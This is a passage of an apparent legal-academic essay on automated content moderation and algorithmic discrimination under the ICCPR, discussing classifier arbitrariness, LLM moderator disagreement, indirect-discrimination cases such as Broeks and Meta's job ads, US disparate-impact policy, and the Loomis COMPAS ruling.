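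Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran a test closer to real platform moderation, using 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky and giving each model the network's policy. With the full policy, two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, mostly chose the same label. On posts that Bluesky itself had moderated, their agreement was 0.78 on AC1, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and it was higher on the other posts. Adding detailed rules to the bare definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought their labels closer to human judgments. This fits the Committee's insistence on precise rules, since more exact wording led to fewer unnecessary restrictions.

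When the two models disagreed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. One might cite the definition of rudeness and the other an exception for harsh but substantive criticism. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the disagreements largely reflect different interpretations rather than random variation. If so, the models resemble judges who read a statute differently, which would not be a violation under Gomez and colleagues' argument. But the researchers asked for the citations only after each model had decided. A model can produce a plausible citation for an answer it reached in some other way, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disputed case, and their agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.27.

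None of these studies changed only the random seed, so they do not show whether large models conflict by chance as often as the 2024 classifiers did. However, *Digital Guardians* reports that most of the systems it analysed can give different answers when run twice on the same text, a possibility the 2024 classifiers did not raise. A user could then lose a post that the same system, under the same rules, had allowed a minute earlier. That would be very close to a judge tossing a coin, and the defence that a deployed model is fixed would fail.

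Results do not seem to change often when the same input is run again. The therapy study ran each conversation five times and found that few results changed, usually only in a secondary category. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested moderation systems five times and found that the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.0074, or about three-quarters of a percentage point. However, accuracy can stay constant while individual decisions change. For example, a system that wrongly removes one post on Monday and a different one on Tuesday has the same score on both days.

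Models also change between versions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how AI companies restrict their own models' answers and found changes over time that the companies had not documented. If a platform replaced its classifier every month without changing its published rules, the same post could be allowed one month and removed the next. Users could no longer rely on experience to predict what the platform would allow, and foreseeability is part of what the "provided by law" requirement protects.

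### The same mistake everywhere

Gomez and colleagues take the phrase "algorithmic leviathan" from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose article *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) reaches a rather different conclusion. Creel and Hellman, who write mainly about jobs and loans, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, and that the problem arises when a person gets the same decision wherever they apply.

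They think an "arbitrary" decision is most plausibly one made by a tool that serves its owner's purposes badly. They reject two other meanings: unpredictable, because an applicant has no general right to a predictable employer, and unconstrained by rules, because an algorithm is a set of rules. A bank that uses a poor scoring model turns away people who would have repaid. This is a business mistake, but the bank has no duty to applicants to be good at making money. Rejecting them because of their race, by contrast, would wrong them even if the policy were profitable.

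Suppose every bank buys the same model. Anyone it misjudges loses access to credit altogether. Creel and Hellman hold that an exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that an arbitrary exclusion has none. Even a model that serves the banks well might not justify so much harm. Competition among vendors might not help either, because firms that train on the same few public datasets may produce models that make the same errors.

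Creel and Hellman's first claim does not fully apply to speech. They make an exception where another right requires decisions to be non-arbitrary, and Article 19 arguably creates such a right, at least against a state. They also accept that someone who announces criteria and invites people to rely on them may wrong those people by using different ones. Platforms publish their rules, and users write posts with those rules in mind. A user could therefore complain of a single arbitrary removal without disputing their claims about banks.

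Their second claim applies well to content moderation. A person whose post one platform wrongly removes can often publish it on another. If all the large platforms used the same moderation service, that person would have nowhere comparable to publish it. On this view, the disagreement between systems that Fasching and Lelkes document partly protects speakers. They worry that seven systems treat the same sentence differently, but the speaker would be worse off if all seven wrongly removed it. If the sentence really was hateful, though, its target would be better off if all seven removed it.

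### Voting, randomising and asking a person

Creel and Hellman would break up the uniformity with randomness. An employer could keep several equally good models and pick one at random for each applicant, so that no qualified person fails every time. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the research, distinguishes deliberate randomness, which can be useful, from arbitrariness that nobody controls.

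Random selection makes sense for jobs, because an employer with one vacancy must disappoint somebody, and a lottery among equally good candidates is a recognised way of being fair. Platforms have no such shortage, because they can leave one lawful post up without taking another down. Picking a model at random for each post would also mean treating identical posts differently, which is what made the coin-tossing judge objectionable. A ministry would find that hard to defend under Article 19.

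The opposite remedy is to take a majority vote among competing models, as Emily Black and others do in work that Gomez and colleagues cite. This largely removes the influence of the seed when the models lean strongly one way, but it leaves close cases substantially to chance. Suppose an operator trains 35 new models and each flags a particular post with a probability of 14%, independently of the others. The chance that a majority flags it is less than one in a million, so the operator would get the same result from almost any batch of seeds. If each model flags the post with a probability of 45%, a majority will flag it more than a quarter of the time.

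Combining models by majority vote can also make a shared mistake permanent. For example, 86% of equally accurate models might wrongly flag a lawful post in a minority dialect. If ten platforms each trained one model, and the models erred independently, there would be about a 78% chance that at least one platform left the post up. If all ten instead used a majority vote of many such models, the post would almost certainly disappear from all of them. Each platform's decisions would be less arbitrary in the measured sense, but the speaker would be worse off. Fasching and Lelkes, who recommend combining models to reduce differences in how systems treat groups, would need to check for this.

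Other methods adjust the models themselves. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes corrections that reduce disagreement among good models, with some loss of accuracy. An operator may find this worthwhile, but greater agreement would do little for people whose posts are removed because of the extra errors.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that taking a vote among copies of a model discards useful information. They gave five copies of one language model different instructions, such as to focus on preventing harm or on protecting free expression, and had each judge 1,000 items of possible hate speech. A signal that combined the copies' decisions with the similarity of their written justifications had a correlation of 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.34 for a measure of how evenly the copies had voted.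 When the copies gave similar justifications but reached different conclusions, the correlation was 0.52. They would send such cases to a person, since more computing may not settle a conflict between values.

The correlations are moderate, and the researchers did not measure how much the answers would change if they ran the copies again. They also deliberately created the disagreement by giving the copies different priorities, so some of it is not the kind that a seed produces. Even so, referring contested posts to a person looks like the most promising of the remedies under Article 19, because it supplies the individual judgment that the Committee expects where the software's answer is least reliable. The workload depends on how many posts are contested. A platform that handled a million restrictions a day and found a third of them in doubt would need moderators to review more than 300,000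 posts a day. It could reduce that number by referring only the near-even splits, where a vote helps least.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual, and an operator could resolve that part with data it already has. It would draw a random sample of real posts and a separate sample of posts its system had removed. It would then retrain its current model perhaps 20 times with different seeds or, if it uses a language model with written instructions, run each post 20 times. It should publish the average for each sample and the number of posts with each split in the results, from 19–1 to 10–10.

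It would also need a fair human comparison. Twenty trained moderators, working separately from the same written policy, should judge a subset of the same posts, so that the human panel has as many chances to disagree as the models do. Moderators are not a perfect standard. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of cases that divided moderators on Reddit, found that language models still tend to miss subtle trolling and other borderline behaviour, which people also disagree about.

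If the near-even splits were rare and occurred mostly on posts that also divided the moderators, the seed would be a minor issue. The main problem would be a vague rule, which the Committee's legality test already covers. But if the models often split on posts about which all 20 moderators agreed, the operator would be enforcing a clear rule unreliably. If it kept removing such posts without human review, its claim that the removals were necessary would be very weak.

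The remaining question is whether "provided by law" requires only a clear rule or also a reliable way of applying it. This is a legal question that a tribunal, not an experiment, would have to settle. A suitable case would involve removals ordered by a state, a user who lost a lawful post, and tests by the operator showing that its models classified that post differently. A tribunal could decide such a case on necessity alone, by holding that the state had given no individual reason for the removal. To accept the broader claim made by Gomez and colleagues, a tribunal would have to go further and find a violation even where the state was entitled to remove the post.

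## When an unequal automated outcome counts as discrimination

The classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained gave conflicting results more often for sentences about some social groups than for others. The researchers call this difference discrimination even when it can be explained. Under the Human Rights Committee's test for Article 26, the difference would also have to be based on a protected ground, and the state could still defend it by showing that it had a legitimate aim and reasonable, objective criteria.

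### The Committee's test

The Covenant prohibits discrimination but does not define it, so the UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 18* (1989) borrows a definition from the UN conventions on racial discrimination and on discrimination against women. The definition covers "any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference" on a protected ground that has the purpose or effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect" matters for software because few developers set out to disadvantage anyone. The Committee adds that equality does not always require identical treatment. For example, the Covenant forbids death sentences for crimes people committed as children.

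The UN Human Rights Committee had already applied Article 26 to unemployment benefits in *S. W. M. Broeks v. The Netherlands* (1987). Broeks was a Dutch nurse whose employer dismissed her in 1979 because of a disability, and the authorities stopped her unemployment payments in 1980. To receive the benefit, a married woman, but not a married man, had to prove that she was the family's breadwinner or had permanently separated from her husband. The government objected that social security belonged to a different treaty, which then had no complaints procedure. The Committee answered that Article 26 does not oblige a state to provide social security, but that any law it passes on the subject must not discriminate. By the same reasoning, a state need not offer housing subsidies, but if it uses software to award them, Article 26 applies to the result.

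The government's other defence resembles one that a developer might offer for a predictive model. Virtually all married men with jobs had been breadwinners, it explained, so officials had no need to check. Sex was an accurate predictor, in other words, and using it saved work. The Committee still found the distinction unreasonable, noting that Dutch civil law gave both spouses equal rights and obligations over their joint income. It accepted that the government had not intended to discriminate and found a violation anyway. So a state cannot justify using sex in a model merely by showing that it improves the predictions. (The Committee's reasoning on this point is brief, and it did not consider whether some generalisations might be accurate enough.)

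The Dutch law explicitly singled out married women, but many automated systems contain no such rule. The UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Althammer et al. v. Austria* (2003) is more relevant to these systems. Twelve retired employees of a social insurance board in Salzburg had lost a monthly household allowance of 220 schillings, while the board raised its monthly benefit for each child from 260 to 380 schillings. An employee with two eligible children gained 20 schillings a month. Most of the retirees had no children young enough to qualify, and they argued that the change discriminated against them in effect.

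The Committee accepted that a neutral rule can discriminate, but only if its harmful effects fall exclusively or disproportionately on people with a protected characteristic and it lacks objective and reasonable grounds. It found that employees without children of the right age had also lost the allowance, and that the retirees had not shown that they were disproportionately affected. It added that the change would have been justified in any case. Austrian courts had found that the change moved limited money towards families and cost the retirees less than 1% of their benefits.

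### A filter that errs twice as often in one dialect

Suppose a ministry runs a national discussion site and uses a filter to remove incitement to violence. In one day, people publish 100,000 lawful posts in a minority dialect and 900,000 in the standard language. The filter wrongly removes 4,000 of the dialect posts (4%) and 18,000 of the standard-language posts (2%).

A gap of this size is realistic. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk, although the software did not use ethnic origin or skin colour as an input.

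The claimants first have to show that the difference is real. If auditors checked only 200 lawful posts in each dialect, they would find eight mistakes in one and four in the other. If the filter treated both dialects alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With 1,000 posts from each, the mistakes would number 40 and 20, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

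They also have to choose a measure, because the same disparity can look large or small. Speakers of the dialect are twice as likely to lose a lawful post, yet 96% of their lawful posts stay up, compared with 98% for everyone else. American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring in 1978, under which a group's success rate is suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. The ratio here is 0.98, so the filter would pass easily. The Committee has no numerical threshold of this kind.

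The ministry might find a measure on which the filter treats the dialect and the standard language equally. Suppose people also publish 5,000 incitements in the dialect and 22,500 in the standard language, and the filter catches 80% of each. It then removes 4,000 incitements and 4,000 lawful posts in the dialect, and 18,000 of each in the standard language. In both, half of the removals are mistakes. But the dialect has twice as much incitement for every lawful post, and when those ratios differ, no imperfect filter can simultaneously equalise the share of removals that are mistaken, the share of lawful posts removed and the share of incitement missed. Someone who has posted nothing unlawful has good reason to care most about the 4% of lawful dialect posts that are removed. A tribunal concerned with that person's rights would probably start with that figure and consider the incitement figures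 later, as part of the ministry's justification.

Next, the claimants need a protected ground. The Covenant lists language, and a tribunal might well accept that this includes dialect. If not, the claimants would have to connect the dialect to race or national origin, and the gap would probably shrink. Suppose members of an ethnic minority write 80% of the lawful posts in the dialect and 10% of those in the standard language. They lose 5,000 of their 170,000 lawful posts, or 2.9%, while everyone else loses 17,000 of 830,000, or 2.0%. The minority's loss rate is about 1.4 times that of everyone else, compared with a twofold difference between dialect and standard-language posts.

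Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, but the ministry would lose at this step if an official had chosen this filter because it suppressed the dialect. Saving the cost of human moderators may also be legitimate, but it hardly justifies placing more of the burden on speakers of one dialect.

Most of the argument would then be about the criteria. Suppose the ministry could reduce wrongful removals in the dialect to 2% only by raising the threshold for posts written in it, which would spare 2,000 lawful posts a day but let through 1,000 more incitements. A tribunal could reasonably accept the existing filter, at least while the ministry looked for something better. But suppose the engineers had trained the filter on very few posts in the dialect, and adding a few thousand more would close most of the gap without letting any more incitement through. The ministry could then defend the filter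 only by saying that it had not collected those posts.

Predictive multiplicity can help the claimants here. Gomez and colleagues cite work by Amanda Coston and others on searching among equally accurate models for a fairer one. If a different random seed would have given the ministry an equally accurate filter with a much smaller gap, it is hard to see what aim the larger gap serves.

Appeals can also widen the gap. Suppose moderators reverse 90% of the wrongful removals in the standard language but only 30% of those in the dialect, because few of them can read it. The error rates after appeal are then 0.2% and 2.8%, a fourteenfold difference that an audit of the software alone would miss.

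### Whether every unequal rate is discrimination

Gomez and colleagues would not need most of these facts, because they consider any difference in measured arbitrariness between groups enough to count as discrimination. They are also stricter about discrimination than about free expression. A clear explanation for the difference would not be a defence, because they think everyone is entitled to have the same rule-based approach applied to their speech.

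In their results, the classifiers trained on ToxiGen gave conflicting answers on 35% of anti-LGBTQ sentences and around 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. The gap between these two groups was wider for the classifiers trained on Jigsaw, which also gave conflicting answers on racist sentences more than twice as often as on misogynist or misandrist ones. Their chart plots arbitrariness and pairwise disagreement for each group, using four collections of sentences combined.

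Earlier, where it introduces the argument, the article gives figures of 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist statements. These figures differ from the later ones partly because they compare different groups, but the figure for misogyny and misandry is also lower, at 20% rather than around 30%. The numbers also don't match the Jigsaw result, since 38 is slightly less than twice 20. The results section is the better source for the group differences.

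All these groups are the people a sentence is about, not the people who wrote it. If a classifier handles an anti-gay insult inconsistently, the post at risk belongs to the person who wrote the insult. Gomez and colleagues give two reasons why the targets' rights are still involved. Targets of abuse get less protection than other people when a filter misses it, and a filter may remove posts by members of a group who use slurs among themselves. Both concerns are sound, but the second requires evidence about who wrote the posts, which the experiment does not provide. It also puts hatred of women and hatred of men in one category, so it cannot show whether the classifiers treat the sexes differently.

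A higher conflict rate also does not show whether the classifiers are missing more anti-gay abuse, deleting more harmless sentences about gay people, or both. A tribunal would need a separate rate for each error, because the two errors harm different people in different ways.

As a legal standard, the rule is too strict. Two groups will almost never have exactly the same rate, so nearly every classifier would be unlawful, including one that conflicted on 30.1% of sentences about one group and 30.0% about another. An operator could also comply by making the classifiers less stable on misogynist sentences until they conflicted on 35% of those too, which would equalize the rates without helping anyone. The UN Human Rights Committee avoids these results by considering the reasons for a difference.

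Gomez and colleagues could make the better argument that a random seed is not a criterion at all, so it cannot be a reasonable and objective one. That is true, but the seed does not explain why conflict is more common for one group. The sentences about that group may be subtler, so that people would struggle with them too, or the developer may have supplied too few examples. A tribunal should ask for the explanation, because the first would partly support a defence and the second would not.

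### Facebook's job advertisements

Two national bodies have applied indirect discrimination to a system in everyday use, and both found against Meta. They relied on national and European equality law, not the Covenant, but the concept is close to the one in *Althammer*.

The evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign group that placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries between 2022 and 2023 and recorded who saw them. Meta does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, so the group was testing Facebook's own delivery system. According to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, published by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, 97% of the people who saw the receptionist vacancies were women and 96% of those who saw the mechanic vacancies were men. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes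 on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives lower figures for the countries combined, with men making up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

Such evidence is hard for an individual to obtain. A rejected borrower at least knows that the bank turned her down, but a woman who never saw a mechanic's vacancy does not know that there was anything to see. Global Witness could detect the pattern because it bought the advertisements. (Facebook tells advertisers the sex and age of their audience but not its ethnicity, so a similar test for race would be considerably harder.)

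Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the figures to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* explains that the Institute applied Dutch equal treatment legislation, which rests partly on EU law, and classed showing job advertisements as a service. The complainants did not have to prove how the algorithm worked. Their research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta's Irish subsidiary failed to rebut. The Institute also held that the company has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any it finds.

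Meta had conceded that a user's gender could be an input to the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. If the system shows a woman fewer vacancies because its data record her as female, one could call this direct discrimination, for which European law allows far fewer justifications. The Institute instead found indirect discrimination, which was easier to establish because it depends on the outcome, not on how the model works.

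Dotto reported for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the decision is not legally binding, though experts told her that a court hearing the case later would have to consider it. Meta declined to comment. In 2023 it had pointed to its restrictions on how advertisers target ads, but these do not address a complaint about Meta's own delivery system.

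France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and French women's organisations. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the Defender found the system breached French anti-discrimination law by treating users differently according to gender. French law also divides the burden of proof, so the complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination and the other side must then show an objective justification. The Defender could only recommend changes, and gave Meta's Irish and French companies three months to report what they had done. Meta replied, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options".

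Meta does have an argument on the merits, which is that it tries to show people the advertisements that will interest them most. A Facebook spokesperson said this to Global Witness when the group complained to British regulators about the same system. The aim is legitimate, and if fewer women click on mechanics' vacancies, sex may well help to predict interest. But the assumption about married men in *Broeks* was also mostly correct, and that did not justify the distinction. A woman who wants to repair cars is not shown the vacancy because of what other women clicked on. A model that used her own searches and work history could serve the same aim while relying less on her sex.

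### Whether an operator may correct the difference

An operator that finds such a gap may worry that correcting it is also unlawful, because doing so means considering a characteristic it is legally required to ignore. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked the Netherlands Institute whether it could make such a correction. Breeze's algorithm estimated how likely two users were to like each other, partly from their earlier choices, and used the estimate to decide whose profile to show to whom. The company suspected that people with darker skin or origins outside the Netherlands were getting fewer chances as a result. On 6 September 2023 the Institute answered that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination.

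The bias Breeze suspected came from its users, who are free to choose whom they meet. But the company was responsible for software that turned their choices into a general disadvantage, which affected even people who had no such preference. The same reasoning applies to a job advertisement whose audience depends on other people's clicks.

The answer should be similar under the Covenant. In general comment No. 18, the Committee accepts temporary preferential treatment for a disadvantaged group as "legitimate differentiation", as long as it is needed to correct discrimination in fact. Many technical corrections give nobody a preference. If a developer adds training examples in a neglected dialect, the filter simply makes fewer mistakes. An employer that lowers the passing score for one group of job applicants would need a stronger justification, because another applicant might lose the job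 as a result.

In practice, Breeze could hardly confirm its suspicion without some information about its users' skin colour or ethnic origin, but European data protection law forbids companies to process data about ethnicity unless an exception applies. A company can therefore have a duty to correct a disparity that it is not clearly allowed to measure. It could ask volunteers for the information or test the algorithm on invented profiles, but both methods give a less complete picture.

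### Traits that no list protects

Every list of protected characteristics includes sex and ethnicity, but a model can also sort people by combinations of traits that no legislator has considered. Suppose a lender's software finds that people who apply at three in the morning from an old phone often default, and starts to refuse them. If most of these applicants are night-shift cleaners from one ethnic minority, the refusals may be indirect racial discrimination, and the lender will have to justify them. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the same point about postcodes, which a firm can use as a stand-in for ethnicity. Applicants who have nothing in common except the hour and the phone are much less likely to have a claim.

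The gap is wider in EU legislation than in the Covenant. The main EU equality directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but for services such as loans they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. A pensioner whom a credit model rejects because of age is protected only if national law goes further. The Covenant's list is longer and ends with "other status". In *Gueye v. France* (1989), the Committee used those words to protect retired Senegalese soldiers of the French army, whose pensions France had frozen because of their nationality. However, the Committee has decided such cases one at a time and has no general definition of a status.

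A tribunal could read "other status" to include any group that a model creates. The argument for this is that the night-time applicants are in some ways worse off than a recognised minority. They do not know they belong to a group, so they cannot organise or complain, and if every lender buys the same model, they will be refused everywhere. But every decision sorts people by some characteristic. If the hour of an application were a protected status, a missed payment presumably would be too, and lenders would have to defend each of their criteria in court.

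A narrower reading would protect only traits that people cannot change or should not have to change. This would exclude the missed payment and probably the old telephone. The applicants would then need a rule that does not depend on group membership, such as the AI Act's right to an explanation or a consumer law that required lenders to use relevant criteria.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

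American lawyers, who call indirect discrimination "disparate impact", did much to develop the idea. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not use tests that excluded Black workers disproportionately and had no proven connection to the job. British law soon borrowed the principle, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991.

The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority. He argued that it treats any difference in outcomes as evidence of discrimination and pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates discrimination at work, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact.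 In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

The same month, Trump issued an order against state AI laws, objecting that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The Dutch Institute took almost the opposite view in the Breeze case. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a true result. If a filter wrongly deletes lawful posts in a dialect, correcting it makes the results more accurate. But if women click less on job ads for mechanics, showing them more of these ads may make the system's click predictions less accurate, and the operator has to decide whether clicks were the right thing to predict.

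Despite the retreat, the 1991 statute still stands, and workers can sue without the Commission's help. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed applicants over 40 to proceed collectively on a disparate-impact claim against Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. But private litigants need money and evidence, which a federal investigator could have supplied. Gupta Wessler's *Women truck drivers file complaint against Meta for algorithmic discrimination against women* (2022) describes a charge, similar to the later European complaints, that women drivers brought to the Commission over Facebook's job advertisements. A group with the same figures could not expect the Commission to pursue a disparate-impact claim for it today.

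American law had already pushed Meta to adopt the kind of remedy that the European bodies later wanted. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department case over housing advertisements and agreed to build a new delivery system. The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the wider audience the advertiser chose, and adjusts delivery to narrow differences by sex and estimated race. Meta later extended it to job and credit advertisements in the United States. Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes worldwide.

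This complicates the proposal to use the Covenant as a common standard. The United States remains bound by Article 26, and a change in domestic enforcement does not alter how the Committee interprets it. But the United States had already recorded a looser understanding of permissible distinctions when it ratified the Covenant. Governments still broadly agree that deliberate discrimination is wrong, but they agree much less about unintended effects, which prompt most complaints about software. If an auditor finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men, the finding can create a presumption of discrimination in Amsterdam that the employer has to rebut. In Washington, the same finding would support a private lawsuit, but the responsible federal agency would probably decline to act on it.

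## What fair process requires outside a courtroom

Article 14 of the Covenant guarantees a fair hearing, but it governs courts and tribunals, and most automated decisions come from government offices and companies. If a woman suspects that a bank's software refused her a loan because of her sex, Article 14 can oblige the state to let her dispute reach a court eventually. Any duty the bank has to her before then, such as hearing her complaint, must come from other law.

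### When a court must be available

Outside criminal cases, Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing only in a "suit at law". The French and Spanish texts of the Covenant, which have equal authority, refer instead to rights of a civil character, and the drafting records do not settle the difference. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) bases the test on the nature of the right in dispute, not on who the parties are or which body national law has put in charge. Disputes about contracts, property and civil wrongs such as negligence qualify, as do similar disputes with the state, for instance over social security benefits, soldiers' pensions or the use of public land. The Committee decides case by case whether other kinds of dispute qualify.

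Article 14 also guarantees a tribunal only if national law gives the person an entitlement to what she is claiming. The Committee has applied this rule to people who wanted a promotion in the civil service or an appointment as a judge. It also excludes deportation and the ordinary discipline of civil servants, soldiers and prisoners. A ministry could therefore use software to choose whom to deport without triggering the right to a tribunal, even though few automated decisions could matter more. Other procedural guarantees might still apply.

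Where the guarantee applies, a tribunal must decide the dispute at one stage at least. Article 14 therefore allows a benefits agency to let a program stop a payment, provided that the claimant can then take the agency to an independent tribunal. The state may restrict her access only by legislation, for a legitimate aim, and without destroying the substance of the right. High fees can also breach the guarantee. If the program wrongly cuts her benefit by €40 and suing costs €300, she has little practical access to a tribunal.

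A worker dismissed by a company's software has a contract dispute, so the state must give him access to a court. The refused borrower usually has no entitlement to the loan, but if national law forbids sex discrimination in lending, she probably has a right that a court must be able to rule on. In both cases, Article 14 regulates the court and does not oblige the company to give reasons or listen to anyone before the lawsuit begins.

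### Articles 14 and 19 read together

Gomez and colleagues apply fair process to content moderation by reading Article 14 together with Article 19. On their reading, the two articles jointly require any restriction of a fundamental right to be impartial, fair and prescribed by law. They take this to mean that moderation by a classifier must be explainable, accountable and rule-based. They call a model accountable if people can understand, challenge, scrutinise and revise it, so an explanation is necessary but not enough.

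The demand for rules has the firmest basis, because Article 19 itself requires that any restriction be provided by law. When a state restricts speech, a duty to give individual reasons also follows fairly directly from Article 19's necessity test, so neither requirement depends on Article 14. For the chance to challenge a removal, a better basis than Article 14 is the right to an effective remedy in Article 2(3), which does not require a tribunal. Gomez and colleagues also cite the voluntary UN Guiding Principles, under which companies should offer people a way to complain.

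The remaining requirements go beyond the treaty. Article 14 requires tribunals to be impartial, and a moderation team is not a tribunal. Gomez and colleagues argue that their coin-tossing judge is partial because the coin affects groups differently. For the Committee, however, impartiality means that a judge must not be prejudiced, prejudge the case or improperly favour one side, and that the tribunal must also appear impartial to a reasonable observer. Unequal effects on groups fall under Article 26. Platforms have a more obvious problem with impartiality because their own staff decide the appeals against them. "Explainable" also goes beyond the treaty if it means that somebody must be able to describe the model's inner workings. A ministry can justify a removal by pointing to the words in the post and the rule they broke, whether or not anyone understands the classifier that flagged them.

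The Committee has linked the two articles in a more limited way. In a complaint against Sri Lanka, criminal defamation charges against a journalist had been pending for several years. The Committee found that the delay breached Article 14 and also unduly restricted his expression, because it left him uncertain and intimidated. Article 14 already applied to him, however, because he faced criminal charges. A lawyer can use this case to argue that an unfair procedure may itself violate free expression, but not that every restriction on expression requires court procedure.

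Legislators could still adopt everything Gomez and colleagues ask for. A national court may also find similar duties in its own constitution, as Colombia's Constitutional Court did when it applied due process to a platform.

### A score that the defendant could not check

Even a defendant in a criminal court may be unable to contest a software assessment of him. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its one-to-ten scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, and imposed sentences that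 together included six years of confinement.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not show the scores were wrong without knowing how the software had calculated them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered that he could at least check the information it used. His report listed 21 questions and answers, one of which stated that police had arrested him 12 times. He could correct these answers or use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

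Checking the inputs can catch factual errors, but it does not test the calculation. If the report recorded 12 arrests when there had been 10, Loomis could point out the mistake. But if the formula gave an arrest at seventeen twice the weight of one at thirty-five, he could not object, because he would not know about the weighting. His expert witness added that the judge did not know about it either, and could not tell whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

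The court allowed the scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and required four warnings in any report containing them: the developer keeps the weights secret, nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. These warnings are sensible, but every defendant's report would carry the same four, so a judge must still guess how far to discount a particular defendant's score.

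The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, which he used only to corroborate his other findings. If so, Loomis lost little, but a court that uses a score as corroboration presumably thinks it adds some reason for confidence, and the defendant then has an interest in showing that it does not. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect due process.

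The case arose under the United States Constitution, so it does not interpret Article 14. The UN Human Rights Committee requires "equality of arms", under which each side must be able to contest all the other side's arguments and evidence. The prosecution in Wisconsin relied on the scores in arguing for the sentence. Loomis and the court had the same copy of the report and, as far as the opinion shows, the prosecutor did not know the weights either. This arguably made the two sides equal, but it did less to ensure that Loomis could contest the evidence.

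Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes the stricter view in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). She objects that prosecutors in many countries rely on evidence from software whose owners shield it from meaningful challenge. Her example is ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. American courts admitted its evidence in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without an admissibility hearing, while the developer withheld the source code. She wants courts to admit such evidence on the same terms as traditional forensic methods, with no exception for privately owned tools. She would also ban predictive analytics as any basis for detention, whereas Wisconsin lets judges weigh a score alongside other factors.

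Some software that police use never appears in the court record. Police may find a suspect through facial recognition and then ask a witness to pick him out of a set of photographs. If prosecutors present only the witness's choice at trial, the defence has no occasion to question the software that led police to the suspect.

### Whether the judge must be a person

Satterthwaite also interprets the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as requiring a human judge. Neither Article 14 nor the Committee's general comment uses the phrase "human judge". The general comment describes a tribunal by its legal basis and independence, and was written in 2007, when there was no need to specify that a tribunal's members were human.

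Judges defended the requirement to her by arguing that family cases need human understanding, that a defendant's dignity depends on another person deciding his guilt, and that AI cannot give reasons because it cannot reason. The last argument is less convincing now, because current models write out long arguments that are often good. A better version is that a model's written argument may not reflect how it reached its answer, though people sometimes rationalise their decisions too.

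Judicial independence is a stronger argument than any of these. A government that wants to influence a thousand judges has to pressure many people, some of whom will refuse or report it. If the judges all rely on one program, whoever controls it can influence them all at once. Satterthwaite cites research on China, where courts use AI tools to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform to the software. Software used in court administration can also threaten independence. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice about Poland's system for assigning cases to judges. The authorities had not published the system's source code, and in a single draw the system gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none.

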